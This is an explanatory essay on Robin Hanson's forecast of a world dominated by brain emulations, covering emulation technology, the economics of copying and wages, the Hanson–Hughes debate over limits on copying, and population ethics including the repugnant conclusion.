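# Defenses of a World Dominated by Brain Emulations as a Good Human Future

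## What brain emulations are and what kind of world Hanson expects

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain that behaves as that brain would. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has studied for three decades what would happen if such models became cheap. He expects an emulation world, a society in which emulations make up most of the population and do most of the work, with most of them earning little more than it costs to keep them running. He warns that many features of this world may repel his readers. He has also argued, with reservations, that it could be a good continuation of humanity, a claim critics have disputed with him since the 1990s.

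In 1994 Hanson called these models "uploads". Since about 2010 he has called them "ems". The two words mean the same thing.

### How an emulation would work

In his forecast *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) defines an em as a computing device that closely mimics the patterns of signals in one particular human brain, and so has that person's mental habits and style. Building one takes three technologies. A scanner has to record the brain in enough spatial and chemical detail to show each cell's type and connections. Scientists need a model of how each type of cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals on. Computers must be fast and cheap enough to run all the cell models together, connected as the cells were in the scanned brain. With eyes, ears, hands and a mouth attached, real or virtual, the em should talk and work much as the original person did, and it would remember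 being that person up to the moment of the scan. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain.

Hanson, in a talk also titled *The Age of Em*, compares this to moving an old program onto a new computer. A programmer can study the old program, guess how it works and write a new version. Or she can write an emulator, which makes the new machine look like the old one to the program, and then move the program across without understanding it. Designing artificial intelligence (AI) from scratch is like the first method. Brain emulation is like the second, because it requires a good theory of brain cells but no theory of how thinking works.

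The same ignorance limits what anyone can do with a finished em. Hanson assumes that an em's operator can switch it on or off, copy it, erase it, or change its speed, but can make only a limited set of tweaks to its mind. Nobody can combine one person's musical skill with another person's memories, for example. Ems are therefore psychologically close to human, with human attachments and ambitions, and much of the moral argument depends on this.

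*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves "emulation" for a model that produces the right behavior through the same internal causes as the brain, at some chosen level of biological detail, and calls a model that only matches the behavior a "simulation". The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might copy the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or would report that it had none.

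### Hanson's baseline

Hanson presents what follows as a forecast. He said in a talk that he was describing the likely result if people "did the least to avoid it", and that he was not recommending it. He assumes competitive markets and little regulation. He thinks a strong world government could prevent this outcome by restricting copies, but only by inspecting what computers everywhere were running.

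If ems arrive and nobody stops them, employers will copy the best workers, since a trained em can be copied as easily as a file. Hanson expects most ems to descend from about a thousand people, according to the book, or a few hundred, according to the talk. All the copies of one original form a "clan". They share a name, a temperament and every memory up to the point where they split, and they trust one another more than family members do. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, puts the possible size of a single clan at billions or even trillions. The originals would mostly be workaholics, as able as Olympic champions or heads of state.

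Easy copying also drives down wages, as Hanson first argued in 1994. He estimates that once about a thousand scanned people compete for jobs, almost all wages fall to within a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and supporting utilities. A subsistence wage for an em just covers hardware, energy and cooling. Ems earning it would not live in hunger or squalor, because they spend their leisure and most of their working hours in virtual reality, where pleasant surroundings cost almost nothing. How good such a life would be is disputed.

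Ems can run at different speeds, and the cost of running one rises roughly in proportion to its speed. Hanson's best guess is that a typical working em runs at a thousand times human speed. At much slower speeds, jobs would change before an em could finish the career it had trained for, and at much faster speeds, an em would notice delays in signals crossing a city. Ems who grow too inflexible to compete with younger copies can retire at a hundredth of their working speed, which costs a hundredth as much. Most of the work is done by what Hanson calls "spurs", copies that an em splits off for a task of perhaps an hour and that end or retire when the task is finished.

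Hanson expects the em economy to double about every month, while ours takes around fifteen years. His first argument is historical. By his estimate, the human economy doubled every quarter of a million years among foragers, every thousand years among farmers, and every fifteen years under industry, so another similar jump would bring the doubling time down to weeks, though three eras are weak evidence for a trend. His second argument is stronger. Factories can already make machines quickly, but extra machines add little without extra workers, and ems would let factories make the workers too. Monthly doubling for two years would multiply the economy about 17 million times. Hanson thinks the em era might last only a year or two before something else replaces it, and he declines to predict what. For an em running at a thousand times human speed, two years would feel like two thousand and a month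 like most of a century, so this world would seem more stable to ems than ours does to us.

Biological humans cannot earn wages in competition with ems, so in Hanson's phrase they must "retire all at once". But they start out owning all the capital, and if the economy doubles monthly, their investments do roughly the same. As a group they become very rich very fast, even while their share of total wealth shrinks. People who own nothing except their ability to work would starve without insurance or some form of sharing, which Hanson recommends they arrange beforehand. He expects ems to leave the retired humans in peace, much as workers today do not rob pensioners, because both groups depend on the same institutions and an attack on one would threaten the other. This is among his less certain predictions; he says outcomes for humans are harder to foresee because humans are marginal to the em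 economy.

### Will emulation come first?

The forecast depends on ems arriving while only human-like minds can do much of the work. In the book, Hanson assumes that other kinds of AI will then be less than halfway to human-level abilities. He had asked AI researchers with at least twenty years in the field how far the field had moved toward that level in that time, and they typically answered 5 to 10% of the way. At that rate, getting the rest of the way would take two to four centuries.

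By late 2026 that assumption looks wrong. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil discussed whether a burst of progress would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%, and Erdil put it at around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

Brain emulation is moving more slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues reported in 2025 that scientists had complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, only for small animals such as the fruit fly and the worm *C. elegans*. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain was one cubic millimeter, and nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Lack of data limits the models more than lack of computing power does.

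In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and showed a brain model steering a virtual body. Its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), acknowledges that the model largely lacks learning and internal states such as hunger. Two weeks later, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, a team at the University of Washington showed that a worm's connectome could, with enough training, make a fly's body walk, so lifelike movement alone is weak evidence that a model reproduces the animal's brain.

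A stricter test came in October. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) built a network of 172,433 neurons directly from a fly's wiring and, without training it, put it in a simulated body among obstacles. It reached 95% of the odor sources. When they shuffled which neurons connected to which, keeping the number of connections per neuron the same, it reached 18%, so much of its success evidently depended on the real wiring. Some known pathways still failed, and the researchers traced failures to things that a connectome leaves out, such as electrical links between cells and the brain's ongoing activity.

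The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) reports that researchers expect full fly and zebrafish emulations in three to eight years, and an emulation of the human brain, which has 86 billion neurons, in perhaps a few decades. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, guesses that the first human emulation will come in the late 2040s if work on smaller brains succeeds, but says he could be off by 20 to 50 years. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong memo by the user djbinder, quotes that guess and concludes that expected dates for emulation and for human-level AI barely overlap. The memo also puts the cost of running one human emulation at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, far too much for cheap labor.

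Hanson replied to some of this in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a blog post written after the book, where he argued that ems could find work even if computers had already taken most jobs. He reasoned that old technologies often survive beside new ones where tasks vary widely, as they do in mental work. Once brains ran on the same hardware as other software, they might win back tasks that humans had lost. He raised his estimate of the chance that the book would be a useful guide from at least 5% to 80%. But his argument assumes that AI improves by slowly accumulating many specialized tools. He called the rival view, that one team could find a few key insights and soon have a system that does nearly everything better, "pretty crazy". The baseline is now doubtful as a prediction, because employers would have no reason to make trillions of ems if AI of any origin could do all mental work more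 cheaply.

People can debate whether an em world would be good without knowing whether Hanson's prediction is correct, just as they can ask whether it would be good to live a thousand years without knowing whether medicine will ever make that possible. The arguments on both sides are about the value of a world of ems if it existed, so they would stand even if it never did.

### By what standard?

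Three ideas recur throughout that debate. The first is a life worth living, which means a life that is better for whoever lives it than no life at all. A woman with a painful chronic illness may have many bad days and still have such a life because of her friendships and her work. A life can meet this standard and still be much worse than most people would wish for their children.

Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, so adding a life worth living makes things better, other things equal. Suppose wellbeing is measured on a scale where zero marks a life no better than none. Ten billion humans with a wellbeing of 80 each have a total of 800 billion, while ten trillion ems with a wellbeing of 1 each have a total of 10 trillion. A total utilitarian would therefore prefer the ems, while an average utilitarian, who looks at wellbeing per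 head, would prefer the humans.

Status quo bias is the tendency to prefer the current state of things just because it is current. For example, a man shows this bias if he keeps an expensive phone contract only because he already has it, when he would never choose it from the offers available today. Defenders of an emulation world suspect that people who recoil from it have a similar bias.

Hanson presents the book as a forecast but includes a short evaluation. He writes that people usually judge distant futures by how warm and moral the inhabitants seem, and he thinks ems do well by that standard. He thinks they also do well by "utilitarian criteria of how many creatures find their lives worth living". A reader can agree that ems score well on this measure and still reject the measure, because she may care about how well the average life goes, what becomes of biological humans, or whether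 the things she values survive.

If an emulation world came about, would it be a good future for humanity, and by what standard? People also disagree about whether ems would count as part of humanity. Reason's reviewer ended by wondering whether to think of ems as our posterity or as alien replacements, and someone who decides they are replacements may not count trillions of contented ems as a human future at all.

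## Hanson's 1994 essay: why copying lowers wages and why he thought everyone could gain

Hanson (1994) first set out the economics behind this forecast in *If Uploads Come First*. The essay appeared in *Extropy*, a magazine whose readers hoped that technology would free humans from their biological limits. He predicted that copying would push wages down to the lowest pay that any capable upload would accept. He also claimed that almost everyone could still be better off, which requires many more assumptions than the wage prediction.

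The prediction starts from the premise that people get poorer on average when their numbers grow faster than their total wealth. Humans have avoided this for the last few centuries, partly because children take so long to raise. A copied upload starts out as an adult with a profession, so uploads could multiply as fast as factories could build hardware for them, provided somebody paid.

### The contract lawyer

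Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and is offered money to pay for a copy of herself. She is indifferent to having more people like herself around, and she would keep her job, spouse and possessions, so the copy would start from nothing. Hanson thinks she might reasonably agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. The copy could earn a lawyer's wages, so her decision depends on whether those wages would cover some minimum standard of living.

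If wages are well above that minimum, a copy can borrow the money for its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. Suppose that hardware, power and loan payments come to $10,000 a year, that the lawyer thinks life is worth living with another $5,000 to spend, and that contract lawyers earn $100,000. The copy would have $85,000 more than it needed, so she agrees to be copied. The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Each new lawyer lowers the price of legal work a little, and she stops only when the wage gets close to $15,000. If she enjoys the company of her copies, or dislikes competing with them, she will stop at a different wage, but she will still stop.

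Wages would fall even if most uploads rejected this reasoning. Hanson's argument requires only a few who accept it, as long as there are too many of them to conspire to keep their pay high. A lawyer who refuses to copy herself for less than $60,000 cannot get work at $60,000 either, because another woman's copies do it for $15,000. More contract lawyers are working than before, but a large share of them are copies of one person, and many of the original lawyers have lost their jobs. In trades where no upload has any training, copies can also borrow to pay for training.

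Hanson mentions several things that would slow this down. Early uploads would lack good bodies, so he expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers. A large family of copies might also do badly at creative work, because its members think alike. He allows one exception to the competition. As with software, training an upload costs far more than copying her, so some families might agree to limit their numbers and charge more than their labor costs. They could keep their wages up until rivals learned the same skill.

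### How the willing come to dominate

Two things could stop the number of uploads from growing. The first is values, if almost no capable upload thinks a copy is worth making at the going wage. The second is subsistence, if uploads are already so poor that any further cut in their living standard would make them too unproductive to afford even the lower standard.

Hanson accepts that today's values would stop the growth early, since few productive people now would work for bare subsistence. But he expects values to change through selection, as minds whose preferences lead to more copies come to make up most of the population, even if no individual changes their mind. Whenever the wage falls, uploads who will not copy themselves at the new wage stop multiplying, while the rest continue. Copies also inherit their original's values far more reliably than children inherit their parents'. If ten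 uploads in a thousand are willing to copy themselves at the lower wage, and those ten double in number ten times while the others do not multiply, they become 10,240 and make up 91% of the population. Hanson expects this selection to favor capable people "who value life even when life is hard".

Lenders would speed it up, because they want borrowers who will repay, and an upload content with very little can repay more. Hanson later wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that investors would choose people likely to stay flexible, cooperative and productive through a short, hard and childless life. If docile minds were the most productive, the population might consist mainly of trillions of copies of each of a few docile people. In the 1994 essay, he foresaw that somebody might try to reshape uploads' values with the equivalent of drugs, or even with torture. He did not advocate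 this, and suspected that human values already vary enough to make it unnecessary.

Over many generations of copies, Hanson expects selection to favor whatever brings a family of copies the best long-term return on its money, not simply the poorest uploads or those keenest on copying. Uploads who make copies because they like having them around will be numerous for a while, but their share of the population will then shrink. Leisure survives where it makes workers more productive, and "frills" that do not pay for themselves disappear. Children mostly disappear too, because copying a trained adult is much cheaper than raising a child.

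Selection should also change attitudes to death. Suppose an upload could make a copy to attempt a venture that will probably fail, leaving the copy out of money and facing eviction from its hardware. Many people would call that death and refuse. Others would see it as not much worse than getting too drunk to remember a party, since they would lose only what had happened since the copying. The second group can take profitable gambles that the first group turns down, so its members multiply. Hanson and Stuart Armstrong later discussed whether minds selected in this way would be well off or merely willing to take such gambles.

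### A check on the wage argument

*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a later paper by Hanson, presents a formal model that treats machine minds as extra labor. Total labor is human labor plus the labor of machines that can replace it, and the wage is whatever one more unit of labor adds to output. Once machine minds are worth building, investors build them until that wage just covers the cost of the computer, so wages fall as fast as computer prices do. If computer prices halve every two years, and under other assumptions that Hanson considered conservative, economic growth rises from 4.3% a year to 45%. Wages may drop below what a human needs to live on, but human incomes can still rise quickly if humans keep a constant share of all capital.

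Matthew Barnett, then writing for the research group Epoch AI, applied similar economics to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace humans in every job. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, began with a textbook equation for output:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b*

Here *A* is technology, *L* is labor and *K* is capital such as factories and roads. The wage is *a* × *A* × *L*^(*a*−1) × *K*^*b*, which falls when labor grows faster than capital. If capital keeps pace with labor and *a* + *b* equals 1, the wage holds steady. But if something essential, such as land, cannot grow, *a* + *b* is less than 1 and the wage falls anyway. If the sum is 0.9, for example, doubling both labor and capital cuts the wage by about 7%. Better technology can offset this, but Barnett argues that it cannot do so forever, since even 1% growth a year for 30,000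 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129. He put the chance of human wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century.

In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell replied that full automation need not lower wages, even if a robot can do a person's job using a kilowatt-hour of electricity. A kilowatt-hour that can do a day's skilled work is worth a lot, and its price may rise until the robot costs about as much as the worker did. In his analysis, automation alone reliably lowers wages only if robots replace humans very closely and the economy is so crowded that each new worker, human or robot, adds less than the last. He thinks the crowding is weak at present because natural resources earn only a small share of income. But even without crowding, wages can fall toward zero if owners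 move their capital out of tools that help humans and into machines that run without human help. Barnett and Trammell largely agree about the conditions for a fall in wages but disagree about how likely those conditions are.

Trammell's reply points out that competition among copies makes the wage equal to the cost of running one more copy, but does not make that cost low. Hanson's prediction of low wages also depends on hardware becoming cheap compared with other goods, which he assumes. In one of Trammell's examples, where capital has an exponent of one third, a tenfold drop in the capital needed to build a robot cuts the wage by a little over half, even with no shortage of land.

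The writer Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) gave Barnett a different reply in *What About The Horses?*, arguing that AI is not a perfect substitute for people. It might do the work of a thousand programmers but only of two economists, and humans could then specialize where its advantage is smallest. This argument works less well for emulations, because an emulated lawyer has the same strengths and weaknesses as the woman she came from, apart from physical ones, so the original has little left to specialize in. If emulations became cheap, Hanson's wage prediction would be better supported than Barnett's. The main exception Hanson allows is that customers might keep spending a fixed share of their income on services that only a biological human can provide, in which case human wages would rise with the economy.

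### How people could gain without wages

Hanson claims only that if society allows uploading and copying, "it is possible to make almost everyone better off". Ordinary people lose most of the value of their ability to work. But total wealth rises, by which he means the market value of all capital, including land, company shares and the earning power of uploads. Someone who owns a share of each kind of capital can gain more from it than she loses in wages. In *What the Future Holds*, Bryan Caplan, another economist at George Mason, summarized Hanson's view as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots." Julian Simon held that growing populations become richer, and Thomas Malthus that they stay poor.

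A rise in total wealth does not automatically help biological humans, because part of it is the uploads' own earning power. Humans share in it only if uploads pay a large fraction of their wages to lenders and ordinary people own shares in those lenders. Hanson thought lenders could secure repayment by refusing any upload whose copies had deliberately defaulted, or by lending to a whole family of copies at once, if the law let them. He wanted to spread ownership by letting people swap fractions of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. If voters demanded more, he thought politicians should tax uploads and copies and give the money to those who would otherwise lose.

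Suppose Ana and Ben each earn $50,000 a year. Ana also owns $300,000 of a broad investment fund that pays 5%, so her income is $65,000. Ben owns nothing. Uploads arrive, both wages fall to zero, and the fund grows tenfold in value and still pays 5%. Ana now receives $150,000 a year, and Ben receives nothing. Because their combined income has risen from $115,000 to $150,000, a tax that moved $60,000 a year from Ana to Ben would leave both better off. If the fund had grown only fivefold, their combined income would have dropped to $75,000, and no transfer between them could have restored both their earlier incomes.

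The copies themselves get poorer. Hanson said that this was no loss from their point of view, because by choosing to copy themselves they show that they prefer many poorer copies to one richer one, just as parents accept the expense of children. His debate with James Hughes was mainly about whether bringing someone into existence benefits them at all. Even if it does, the argument applies only when people choose to copy themselves. Hanson warned that an upload who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies tortured into slave labor. In his IEEE Spectrum article he allowed that cheap machine minds might legally be slaves, and said that his conclusions did not much depend on this. That may be true of his conclusions about wages, but we can't infer from a slave's existence that she finds her life worth living.

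Hanson himself noted that his proposed tax also has an awkward effect. If each copy counts as a person, the tax would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich.

### People who own nothing

Economists distinguish between a change whose winners could compensate the losers and one whose winners actually do. Hanson claims only that the winners from brain emulation could compensate the losers. He conceded that people might fail to diversify and then demand that politicians fix their mistake, and that political systems have often missed deals that would have benefited everyone.

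Many people are in Ben's position. According to Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or negative wealth, and 42% owned no stocks in 2022. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, usually their own homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to an economy of robots and computers. Worldwide, someone in the poorer half of the population owns only about €6,500, according to Bloomberg's *World's Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025). If all of that were in Ana's fund, it would bring in €3,250 a year after the tenfold rise.

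In one scenario modeled in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation raises total consumption by 18% and the capital stock by 63%, but these gains may not protect unskilled households with little wealth unless ownership is broad or the government transfers money to them. A tax heavy enough to stop automation would eliminate the gains. This supports Hanson's preference for taxing copies over banning them, but it also means that his good outcome depends on someone making the transfers.

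Hanson has since worked out a plan for the insurance he recommends to people without assets. In *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, he proposes splitting a share of a broad fund into two claims. One pays out only if automation suddenly takes most jobs by a set date, and the other only if it does not. Workers would buy the first and investors the second. He estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% annual risk would cost about $300 a year. But he reports that he has not persuaded any of the many people he knows who worry about AI to pursue the idea.

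Others expect governments to support people who can no longer live on wages. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that wages will collapse while most people grow far richer from assets and public transfers. Their essay, *Life after work*, was written for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. Over a century, public social spending in developed countries has risen from under 10% of national income to between 15% and 35%. They accept that people with almost no capital might starve, but consider the risk small for citizens of rich democracies, who are a minority of the world's population. Their model of a comfortable future is Qatar, where migrants do 94% of the work and citizens receive most of the welfare benefits.

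Trammell and Patel think redistribution would be easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to get them to work hard. But it would be harder in another, because owners can move new investment abroad and, without a shortage of workers, could put their robot factories almost anywhere. Hanson's claim that nearly everyone could gain is plausible if wealth grows as much as he expects, but nothing in his economics makes it likely that they would.

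### Why hurry, and how to keep the peace

Hanson opposed delaying uploads and thought there was a case for speeding them up. The earliest uploads would gain experience and a reputation that latecomers could not match, and copies of the first few dozen might fill almost every job. If politicians delayed uploading, computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so the first uploads could run faster, copy themselves more cheaply and gain a larger lead. Delay would also make the transition more sudden, because the supporting technology would be more mature, and he thought sudden transitions were more likely to cause military and social instability.

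This assumes that a delay would stop uploading while computers kept improving. If governments slowed both, the early uploads' lead would not grow. Hanson also leaves out that waiting would give people time to prepare. The gains he promises to ordinary people depend on wider ownership, new kinds of loan contract and a tax system that can identify the people who lose out, all of which take time to build. In 1994 he urged readers to start on them, but most of that work is still undone. That is a reason not to hurry, though it also suggests that people might waste any extra time.

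Uploads who did most of the work might stop repaying their loans and seize everything else. Hanson replied that short people could in principle rise up tonight and kill all the tall people, but they don't, partly because another group, such as blond people, might be next and partly because some of their best friends are tall. He argued that violence is more common between neighboring nations and between segregated classes, so he wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people and to borrow and trade through the same institutions. He warned against banishing them to space or the sea, treating them as property, or taxing them especially heavily. The last warning limits his fallback of taxing copies to support everyone who had lost a wage, because a light tax would raise enough only if the upload economy were already enormous.

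His later forecast also makes such integration harder to imagine. In MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he expects ems to gather in a few very dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, at least for a while. Their speed would also separate them from humans. In 1994 he had written that groups tend to fight when they are separated by geography and culture, so peace between ems and humans would depend mainly on shared courts, banks and property law, with few of the friendships that protect tall people from short ones.

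## The debate with James Hughes: whether people who might exist should count

In claiming that poorer copies lose nothing, Hanson treats existence as a benefit to whoever comes to exist. James Hughes, a bioethicist who was open to uploading but wanted governments to control it, disagreed. In his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), he called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in which a few successful uploads would rule over a multitude working for the cost of their electricity and disk space. Hanson came across the passage in March 2006 and objected on an email list, where they argued for several weeks. They published the exchange, with closing remarks by both, as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes 2007).

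### Forecast or recommendation

Hanson replied that he had mainly tried to forecast what would happen, including the bad parts. He had not predicted a ruling elite, and he had written nothing about inequality among uploads. If he favored either humans or uploads, he said, it was the uploads, who are poorer. He also denied being a libertarian, explaining that economists usually start with a lightly regulated model because it is the simplest, then add regulations to see what changes. He had thought a little about regulating uploads in 1994, but found it messy and decided not to write about it.

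Hughes at first doubted Hanson's assurance that the essay was mainly academic. Its subtitle was "The Crack of a Future Dawn", and in it Hanson promised that almost everyone could gain and recommended taxing uploads only if voters forced politicians to act. Hughes thought it was about as neutral as Karl Marx's *Das Kapital*, which also describes an inevitable process with a good outcome. In his closing remarks he accepted Hanson's assurance but remained skeptical, because Hanson had left out so many ways in which democratic governments might change the outcome.

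Hughes misreported what Hanson had predicted. But Hanson had also made recommendations in the essay, opposing delay and advising politicians to tax uploads rather than ban them. The novelist David Brin, whom the journal invited to comment, thought Hughes had blamed Hanson for the future he predicted, and that analysis should come before prescription. Brin still expected that the computers' owners might want to change the rules, for instance by taxing rapid copying.

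### Could regulation keep wages up?

Hughes wanted governments to slow the transition, move money from rich to poor and guarantee everyone a basic income. He suggested a 50-hour limit on the work week, a ban on drugs or chips that make workers loyal, and labor laws that reserve at least 30% of each upload's computing time for its own enrichment. He also wanted limits on copying, because he thought a right to reproduce has to be balanced against other people's rights.

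Hanson asked who would count as poor. An upload would have much less money than a human, but a human would need much more to stay alive. A large clan might be rich even if each of its copies had almost nothing. Hughes answered that "Rich to Poor will do nicely", but conceded that deciding whether to treat a clan as one rich person or as a vast number of poor ones was a serious problem. He suggested a legislature with one chamber representing personalities and another representing bodies. Hanson leaned toward treating copies as separate people, since they would soon diverge.

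Hanson and Hughes agreed more about wages than their tone suggests. Competition among copies keeps pay close to the cost of making one more, so Hanson argued that a government could raise pay far above that cost only by preventing most uploads from existing. Hughes accepted this but did not think it was a strong objection. He compared such a policy to laws that send children to school instead of to work, which also reduce the economic incentive to have children.

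Hanson also doubted that governments could enforce high wages. He supposed that an upload might earn $1 a year without regulation, and found it hard to imagine regulation raising that to more than $10. In his example, an upload named John Smith wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. Hardware costs $1 a year per worker, but the legal wage is $100. Obeying the law would cost John $1 million a year, while secretly making 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 plus the expense of hiding the computers, and his copies are unlikely to complain. To stop him, officials would have to inspect every computer that could run uploads efficiently, or estimate how many workers every product requires. They would have to do so worldwide, or John could move to a place with no wage law.

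Hughes agreed that this would take global governance, but thought that enforcement might become easy. He admitted that he broke the speed limit every day on his way to work but had received only two tickets in ten years, because catching every speeder would take far too many police. If every car had a tracking device, the state could fine every speeder automatically, and voters could decide whether they wanted that or a higher limit. He thought voters could make a similar choice about monitoring computers.

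John would be tempted to cheat, but that doesn't explain why the limit should be $10, since he could still cut his payroll by 90% at a legal wage of $10 and by 80% at $5. Whether he cheats depends on how likely he is to be caught and how much he would lose. If inspectors found one hidden business in ten and fined it twenty times what it had saved, cheating would lose money on average at any legal wage. Finding that many would be hard, though, because every employee is a copy of the owner.

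Hughes's rule about free time would be much easier to enforce than a high wage. If uploads were allowed to work for only 70% of their computing time, the hardware for each hour of work would cost about 1.4 times as much, far below the tenfold increase Hanson thought possible. Uploads could therefore have protected leisure without a tight limit on their numbers.

### Existing people and possible people

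Hughes defended limits on copying by arguing that potential people have no rights and "only existing people do". He wanted policies to make everyone who will exist as happy as possible, but thought nobody has a duty to bring more people into existence. On this view, a limit on copying wrongs no one, because the uploads it prevents never exist.

Hanson leaned toward counting "creatures who might exist". He thought it was good to create someone whose life would be worth living, just as he appreciated that others had created him and thought they deserved praise for it. If so, any policy that greatly raises uploads' wages has the drawback of preventing vast numbers of them from existing. He added that this "need not be decisive", and that nobody should feel very confident about such questions.

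Hanson can hold this without giving possible people any rights. If a couple decide not to have a daughter who would have had a good life, they violate nobody's rights, but we can still ask whether the world would have been better with her in it. If Hughes is correct about rights, a limit on copying is permissible, but it might still make the world worse.

An example in Michael Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) supports Hanson. Jon and Mary have two children and are thinking about a third, who would have a good life but make theirs slightly harder. A friend advises them that it would be better not to. They have the child anyway and name her Sally. Twenty years later, everything has gone as expected, and the friend says over dinner, in front of Sally, that it would have been better if she had never been born. Most people find the advice reasonable and the dinner remark offensive, although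 both express the same judgment. Huemer concludes that we undervalue people who do not exist yet because it is hard to sympathize with them. Hughes could reply that Sally's interests began to count when she was born. But that would make the friend's judgment true before her birth and false afterward, and Huemer argues that whether the world is better with Sally in it cannot depend on when someone asks.

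Possible people are harder to ignore when their lives would be bad. Huemer imagines a change that slightly benefits everyone alive today and creates ten billion new people who live in constant agony. If only existing people matter, the change is an improvement. Hughes would surely reject that, given his concern for everyone who will exist. He could hold instead that we have strong reasons not to create bad lives but no reason to create good ones. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe several views of this kind, some of which allow enough good lives to outweigh a few bad ones. The others would count heavily against an emulation world in which pirates tortured even a few stolen copies, however many contented copies there were. But they would also count against having children at all, since every generation includes some people whose lives are not worth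 living. Huemer therefore thinks that enough happy lives must be able to outweigh a few unhappy ones.

### The arithmetic

For a total utilitarian, the value of a population is the number of lives multiplied by their average wellbeing:

*V* = *n* × *w*

Suppose that a fixed amount of money *R* supports the whole population and each mind costs *c*. Then *n* = *R*/*c*, and

*V* = *R* × *w*/*c*

With fixed resources, the best population is therefore the one that gets the most wellbeing per dollar. A budget of $1 million a year supports a million minds at $1 each, or 100,000 minds at $10 each. The poorer population has ten times as many members, so its total is higher if wellbeing at $10 is less than ten times wellbeing at $1. If a mind has a wellbeing of 2 at $1 and 15 at $10, the totals are 2 million and 1.5 million. A total utilitarian then prefers the poorer population, even though each mind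 in the richer one is more than seven times as well off.

This is the strongest moral argument against Hughes's limits on copying. By its logic, if a government raised wages tenfold by cutting the number of uploads to a tenth, each remaining upload would have to be more than ten times as well off for total well-being to rise. The example leaves out that a million workers produce more than 100,000 do, which would further favor the larger population.

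One way to resist is to say that a life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above some critical level *k*, which is higher than zero. The value of a population is then

*V* = *n* × (*w* − *k*)

A life between zero and *k* is still worth living for the person who lives it, but it makes the world worse. The critical level reduces the value of every life by the same amount, so it hurts the larger population most:

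| Critical level | A million minds at $1 (wellbeing 2) | 100,000 minds at $10 (wellbeing 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,400,000 |
| 3 | −1,000,000 | 1,200,000 |

In this example, any critical level above about 0.56 reverses the conclusion. At a critical level of 3, the world would be better with no minds than with the million poor minds, even though each is glad to be alive.

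A critical level can also rank a world of tortured people above a world of people whose lives are worth living. Suppose 9,000 people are in torment, each with a wellbeing of −100. With a critical level of 3, their total is −927,000, which is higher than the million poor minds' total of −1,000,000. Huemer considers this ranking much less plausible than the total utilitarian's claim that enough slightly good lives are better than a million wonderful ones. A defender of Hughes could choose a lower critical level, but for any level above zero, enough lives just below it are worse than any given number of terrible lives.

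Total utilitarians can also reject a very poor world without a critical level. Suppose that wellbeing at $1 is only 0.1, because almost the whole dollar is spent keeping the mind running. The million poor minds then have a total of 100,000, far below the 1.5 million of the richer population. If $2 buys a wellbeing of 5, half a million minds at $2 have a total of 2.5 million, more than either. Huemer makes the same point about overcrowding. As a population grows and its members get poorer, total wellbeing rises for a while and then falls, and it is close to zero again by the time lives are barely worth living. With limited resources, a total utilitarian would stop adding people well before that.

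If the number of uploads stops growing because they refuse to copy themselves at the going wage, the last copies have lives that their originals thought only just worth living, so each adds almost nothing to the total value. If growth stops only when wages reach subsistence, minds that value life even when it is hard might still have lives well worth living, and the total could be enormous. Hanson's moral argument is much stronger in the second case, and he does expect selection to push wages down toward subsistence. But the argument also requires that minds willing to live on so little really have good lives.

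### Is the repugnant conclusion repugnant?

Hughes asked whether Hanson was defending the repugnant conclusion, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit named in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to this conclusion, for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better, other things equal, even though its members have lives barely worth living. Hanson replied that it "has never seemed repugnant to me", and that uploads offered a concrete case of it.

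The conclusion follows from principles that are hard to reject. Huemer's main argument compares three worlds. World A contains a million people with a wellbeing of 100. In world A+, the same million have 101, and there are also 99 million new people with a wellbeing of 1. World A+ seems better than A, because everyone who was in A is better off and the new people would rather exist than not. In world Z, all 100 million people have a wellbeing of 3. World Z seems better than A+, because wellbeing is higher in total, higher on average and shared equally. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A, even though A has a million excellent lives and Z has 100 million poor ones.

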